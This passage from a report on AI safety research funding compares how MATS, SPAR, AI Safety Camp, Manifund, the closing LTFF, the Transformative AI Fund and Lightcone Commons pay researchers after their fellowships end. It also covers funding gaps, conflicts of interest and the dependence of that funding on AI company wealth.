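Ten of the 12 people from 6.1 reported funding after MATS, but only six of the 20 from 7.1 did. The published rules for 7.1 still called for outside money, but MATS may already have been paying for part of that extension, perhaps with the October 2024 grant. Or some respondents may not have counted a grant for the extension as funding "after" MATS.

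MATS reported in its autumn 2026 call that 80% of all alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. The figure on its website is now 75%, for those who graduated before 2026. Either a smaller share of the 2025 graduates are working in the field so far, or some older alumni have left it. MATS does not report separate figures for alumni who took part in an extension.

### Whether the program or an outside funder should decide

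This question has received little public debate. Apart from Linch and Parikh's 2023 case for funding that does not depend on Open Philanthropy's goodwill, the arguments here are inferences from the published rules and results.

One argument for letting the program decide is that a mentor has met the fellow every week and can tell a negative result from a badly run experiment, which is hard to judge from an application form. The program can also decide before the stipend runs out, leaving a gap of about two weeks instead of the month or two that LTFF applicants typically waited in 2023.

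A single budget also saves work. Under the old rules, scholars applied separately to MATS and a funder, and both assessed much the same plan. LISA also billed scholars individually for their desks, which MATS said created extra administration for everyone.

The argument for an outside funder is its independence. MATS advertises its publications, its alumni's careers and the share of fellows who continue, and more extensions can improve all three. A fellow with six more months of pay has more time to finish a paper and is not unemployed in the meantime. A program that pays its own fellows therefore has less reason than an outsider to conclude that a project should stop, even if it acts in good faith.

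An outside fund can also compare a fellow with its other applicants, as the LTFF did when it weighed a master's student against marginal MATS graduates. MATS chooses only among its own fellows, and it currently accepts about four in five of those who apply for an extension.

The old system was less independent than it looked. The LTFF also relied on mentors' references, and it got nearly half of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Linch and Parikh's argument still has some merit, because the LTFF's managers could approve a project that Open Philanthropy disliked. Under the new system, mentors and reviewers at MATS can also approve such projects, but only for people MATS has already admitted.

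Double-blind review is the main safeguard that MATS has put in place of the outside funder. A reviewer who doesn't know the fellow cannot favor a friend, and has no paper riding on the decision, as a mentor often does. The evidence that reviewers can pick out the better projects is poor, however. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, compares research plan scores with mentors' ratings and with later publications. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking, the results were:

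| Cohort | Plan score and mentor's rating | Plan score and having a publication |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The publication figures for 9.0 mean little, because MATS (2026) compiled the analysis in May, soon after that cohort finished. The results for 7.0 and 8.0 are more informative, and they show almost no relation between scores and publications. A positive relation would be expected if reviewers spotted the better projects, and a stronger one if high scores also helped fellows win an extension in which to finish them.

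The analysis raises the possibility that reviewers measure something that mentors and publication counts miss, such as how much a project would reduce risk from AI, since important work can be slow to publish. Alternatively, the scores may be mostly noise. In that case, nearly all the useful information comes from the mentor's endorsement, and the decision is less independent than the rules suggest.

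An outside funder might judge the same plans no better than MATS does, but it would also compare extensions with other uses of the money, which doesn't require judging fellows one at a time. When four in five applicants succeed, deciding how many extensions to fund matters more than choosing who gets them. MATS and the funders of its budget now make that decision, and to make it well they need to know what an extension adds. MATS already scores every plan, so it could follow the fellows just above and just below the line for acceptance and publish the results for both groups.

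MATS also selects participants for its new Residency, which will take up to 30 people a year. One track is open to alumni whom MATS describes as temporarily unable to join a frontier lab, as several scholars were after 5.1. Its own team reviews the applications, with outside advice where appropriate, and MATS asks each applicant what they would do without a place. Comparing rejected applicants' answers with what they go on to do would give MATS the evidence it lacks for the extension.

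## Who pays when the program does not, 2025 and 2026

MATS pays for its extension from a budget of millions of dollars a year. SPAR and AI Safety Camp let teams keep working after the program ends, but neither advertises pay for that work.

SPAR offers "options for extension" and says that many mentors invite mentees back for another project or hire them, but it gives no number in its terms for the spring 2026 round. Fellows from other programs can also continue their work by becoming SPAR mentors. SPAR accepts mentors with about the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, and asks MATS scholars to propose something close to their existing research. A MATS alumnus with a half-finished paper could therefore recruit part-time assistants and apply for one of SPAR's grants for research expenses, but would still need money for living expenses. The process is also slow, since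 mentors had to apply by December 5, 2025 for the round that began in mid-February.

Teams at AI Safety Camp can return for another edition. In its 2026 campaign, the camp said that money beyond its basic costs would help it plan for research agendas it hosts repeatedly. Other participants move on to a different program, which keeps them in the field, though often on a new question. One research lead, Tristan Williams, probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, and valued the camp for giving people in that position a finished project that SPAR could judge them on.

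Some camp projects continue with very little funding. Marcel Mir joined a team in the camp's ninth edition that was designing a simple way for AI developers to disclose their training data, as EU law requires. The project grew into a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. SFF gave $10,000 to a data disclosure project, which is presumably this one.

Participants in LASR Labs and PIBBSS face the same sudden loss of income as MATS fellows.

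### Raising the money in public

To raise money on Manifund, a researcher posts a page with a plan, a budget, the team's record, the most likely ways the project could fail, and any other money raised in the past year. The researcher also sets a minimum amount and a funding goal. Visitors make pledges, often with a public comment explaining why. Manifund releases the money once the researcher has signed a grant agreement, the pledges have reached the minimum, and Manifund has approved the project.

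The funding minimum makes it safer to back a project that others may not support. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $15,000. A donor called Jason offered $500, although he wondered why other donors were not more interested. He reasoned that he would pay only if others together offered about 30 times as much, and that his doubt would then matter less.

Ellen also told donors what each level of funding would buy. The camp could facilitate 10 projects for $15,000, run a full edition of 25 projects for $40,000, or pay stipends across 40 projects for $300,000. It raised $45,115, enough for the full edition but not the stipends. A team with an unfinished paper could set out its budget the same way, with the remaining experiments in the first level and a larger study in the second.

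Public comments can also hurt a campaign by discouraging other donors. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave the camp $1,000 but publicly listed several reasons for not giving more, including doubts about its projects to stop or pause AI development.

A researcher who persuades one regrantor may not need to raise money from many donors. Donors can add to a regrantor's budget but cannot withdraw the money, and the regrantor decides which projects get it. Manifund has also handled payments for grantmaking.ai, a newer platform with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. That round is open to individuals without a legal entity and covers exploratory work by people with earlier accomplishments, a description many fellows would fit.

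### When a program's director is also a funder

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, is a Manifund regrantor and one of the reviewers for grantmaking.ai. He knows the MATS fellows best but also has a reason to be generous to them, as MATS does when it funds its own extension. MATS has also raised money on Manifund, enough for about 11 extra scholars by late 2024.

Kidd usually explains each grant in public, including his reservations and any conflicts of interest. When he funded a study of the impact of AI safety organizations, he declared that he co-directed MATS, sat on the board of LISA and advised several other projects. He added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on how well the projects he funded turned out. He covered only some of the study's cost, partly to leave room for other donors, and asked the researcher to publish the key results so that others could spot discrepancies.

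He was less cautious with AI Safety ANZ, an Australian and New Zealand group that he advises without pay. He declared the connection but fully funded two of its projects, a weekend course in AI safety engineering and two months of office space in Sydney. Both were cheap, the office was urgent, and he thought he knew the Australian researchers better than other funders did. Those are reasonable grounds, but because he paid in full, the projects didn't need the approval of a funder with no connection to the group.

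Kidd declared no conflict of interest when he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, although PIBBSS and MATS both raise money from Manifund's donors. If that competition affected his decision, it should have made him give less.

The conflict of interest would be most direct if Kidd paid a MATS fellow to finish a project. Partial funding would work well in that case, because if he covered half of the minimum, at least one other donor would have to find the project worth funding.

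### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF announced its closure on August 11, 2026. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons for the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and noted that the other managers might not share all of them.

One reason was that the fund was no longer so unusual. Few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several funders had large programs for technical research, policy and career changes. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share applications and costs.

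Parikh also found some grants hard to make from inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy were legally complex, and some put CEA's reputation at risk. A charity that pays another charity can rely on the recipient's own legal duties, but when it pays a person, it must itself ensure that the work serves a charitable purpose. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh found that CEA's constraints were shaping what he was willing to consider. He thought CEA had struck a reasonable balance, but he did not want to keep working under it.

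That matters for fellows because most follow-on grants from the LTFF went to individuals. EA Funds still allows grants to individuals under the new fund and is working on faster ways to handle them.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and gave the other $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh, Habryka and possibly other LTFF staff planned to take part in that first round, so Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. One reader welcomed the waiver but said the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people funding them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognized it.

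### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund keeps the LTFF features that mattered most to fellows, small grants to individuals and year-round applications. It covers biosecurity and nuclear risk only where they involve AI, but this narrower scope would exclude few AI safety fellowship projects.

The larger change is that EA Funds has chosen to staff the LTFF full-time, with Lowe Lundin as head of the fund and a program officer to be hired. Previously, LTFF managers mostly did other work and made grants part-time. Parikh defends the part-time model because people who spend all their time on grants lose touch with research and find it harder to develop independent views, but he accepts that small grants benefit from someone's full attention. Given the complaints about slow answers in 2023, the full-time model is probably better for people whose stipends are about to end.

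EA Funds says that quick answers are a top priority, but that it will not publish a target response time until it can commit to one, and that responses will be slower in the first few months. It plans to report its actual response times in quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, and asks people to judge the fund by those reports. Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists the new fund as supported but not recommended, because Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it.

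The fund is also small for now. At the LTFF's median rate of $5,800 a month, the $0.9 million would pay 39 people for four months if the fund spent it on nothing else. In 2023–24, the LTFF spent that much about every seven weeks on average. EA Funds says it could use several times that amount and is asking donors for more.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from funders including Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and several anonymous donors. It uses the S-Process, a method developed for SFF. Each evaluator ranks the projects in the order they would fund them. Funders decide which evaluators to follow and how much money to allocate according to each one's ranking, or choose projects themselves. If several funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the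 round.

For example, suppose one funder is giving away $6 million and another $2 million, and both want a team to have $40,000. The first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. If only the second wants to raise the grant to $60,000, it pays the extra $20,000 alone.

A project can get money if one evaluator with enough backing ranks it highly, even if the others rate it poorly. This partly addresses Linch and Parikh's 2023 concern about depending on one large funder. But the money is less independent than the evaluators, because Moskovitz's fortune also funds many of Coefficient Giving's grants.

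Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says that individuals can apply and offers them fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes responsibility for the grant. It also says that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. This is a problem for AI Safety Camp, which recruits in India and has few other sources of money to pay its teams there.

Funders and evaluators on Lightcone Commons choose whether to make a grant public. If many funders keep their grants private, it will become harder to find out what follow-on funding has achieved. The Transformative AI Fund plans to list its grants in a public database by default, with exceptions for sensitive work.

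By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and published a report on the round.

### When a stipend ends between rounds

At its launch, Lightcone Commons planned a round about every three months, with applications due two months before decisions. It planned the first decisions for October, the next for around January 22, 2027, and the third for late April.

The latest MATS cohort finished on December 4, about 12 days after the deadline for the January decisions. The table shows the time from a fellow's last day to a decision, depending on when they applied. The Transformative AI Fund has no published response times, so the table uses two figures from the LTFF. Bergal and colleagues reported a median of 29 days for 2022 and early 2023, and the average in September 2023 was about two months.

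| | Applied November 20 | Applied December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | 7 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund, if it takes 29 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund, if it takes two months | 7 weeks | 9 weeks |

Over a 20-week wait, a fellow who needed $5,000 a month would spend about $23,000, as much as a four-month grant at the LTFF's median rate. Payment from Lightcone Commons could take another month. Most people could not wait that long and would have taken a job by the time the money came.

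Lightcone Commons partly addresses the wait for funding by letting funders give trusted people a budget for direct grants, which they can make without waiting for the round. If a project later wins money in the round, that money first repays the direct grant. Lightcone Commons hopes that eventually most successful applicants will get at least some of their funding within a week or two, but it expected few direct grants in the first round.

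The Transformative AI Fund is likely to answer sooner, but Lightcone Commons has far more money to give. A fellow should apply to both well before the program ends, even if that means applying with weaker results.

### Organizations or people

EA Funds wants the Transformative AI Fund to help start organizations. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned giving. With that much money, the hard part would be finding people who could spend it well. EA Funds argues that organizations can put the money to good use because they hire people and run projects, and that the field has many programs for training people but few for starting organizations. Founders usually face months of uncertain fundraising, so early grants should persuade more people to start one.

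The spring 2024 MATS extension supports part of this, since few of its scholars got the jobs they wanted at existing safety organizations. Another four months of pay might have helped the others write better papers, but it would not have created any jobs. Ellen similarly wrote in the camp's 2025 appeal that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to "salary funding and org management".

Finishing a paper is cheap. Four months at $5,800 a month costs $23,200, slightly less than the $25,000 that EA Funds gives as an example of a first grant to a new organization. Unlike an organization whose pilot works, the paper may need no more money after that. The fellowship has also already paid for the early work. That doesn't justify continuing a project that has gone badly, but if the main result is in and only the checks and writing remain, a small grant is enough to finish the paper.

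EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and hopes a few great successes will make up for the rest. A nearly finished paper, by contrast, has a good chance of a modest result. A fund looking for great successes could reasonably turn it down, even if it offers good value for money.

Grants to individuals can also lead to organizations. Ellen counts 10 organizations that camp alumni founded, including the AI Standards Lab. Kidd uses the term "Connectors" for researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. Connectors often take years to develop and employers rarely want them, but the few who succeed usually build organizations or teams. Kidd thought they needed a program of 12 to 24 months, much longer than MATS offered in 2024 even with its extension.

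If Kidd is right, some of the founders EA Funds is looking for are now researchers who need a second or third grant. However, he thinks most MATS scholars are "Iterators", whose strength is developing existing lines of research. A job at a new organization would probably suit many of them better than another few months of independent research.

The Transformative AI Fund does not exclude either group, and EA Funds lists individuals and research training among the things it supports. But EA Funds presents the fund as being for people starting something new, and finishing a paper does not fit that description. Applicants may be tempted to describe the last two months of a project as the start of an organization. The fund would do better to say whether it wants to pay for finishing work.

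### Companies, universities and the source of the money

AI companies pay for some outside safety research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners backed a fund of over $10 million in late 2023. Open Philanthropy gave more than twice that amount to MATS alone in May 2025.

Some people in the field want researchers to depend less on these companies. When a commenter raised concerns about the research group Epoch AI, Kidd replied that donations through Manifund would reduce Epoch's dependence on OpenAI. Ellen is more critical and worries that safety research can help companies make dangerous systems look safe. The camp's organizers count alumni taking jobs at OpenAI as a net harm.

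Universities can offer several years of pay through a PhD. Kidd has invited proposals to fund PhDs in AI safety and to help students choose a supervisor and topic. A PhD would suit someone with a long research plan, but it would not help much if a fellow needs eight weeks to finish a paper, because most programs admit students once a year.

Much of the new philanthropic money would come from AI company shares owned by founders, staff and investors. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public.

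Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash could hit Lightcone Commons, Coefficient Giving and the donors to the Transformative AI Fund in the same year, leaving a fellow rejected by one of them with few others to ask. Another person suggested this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had stalled.
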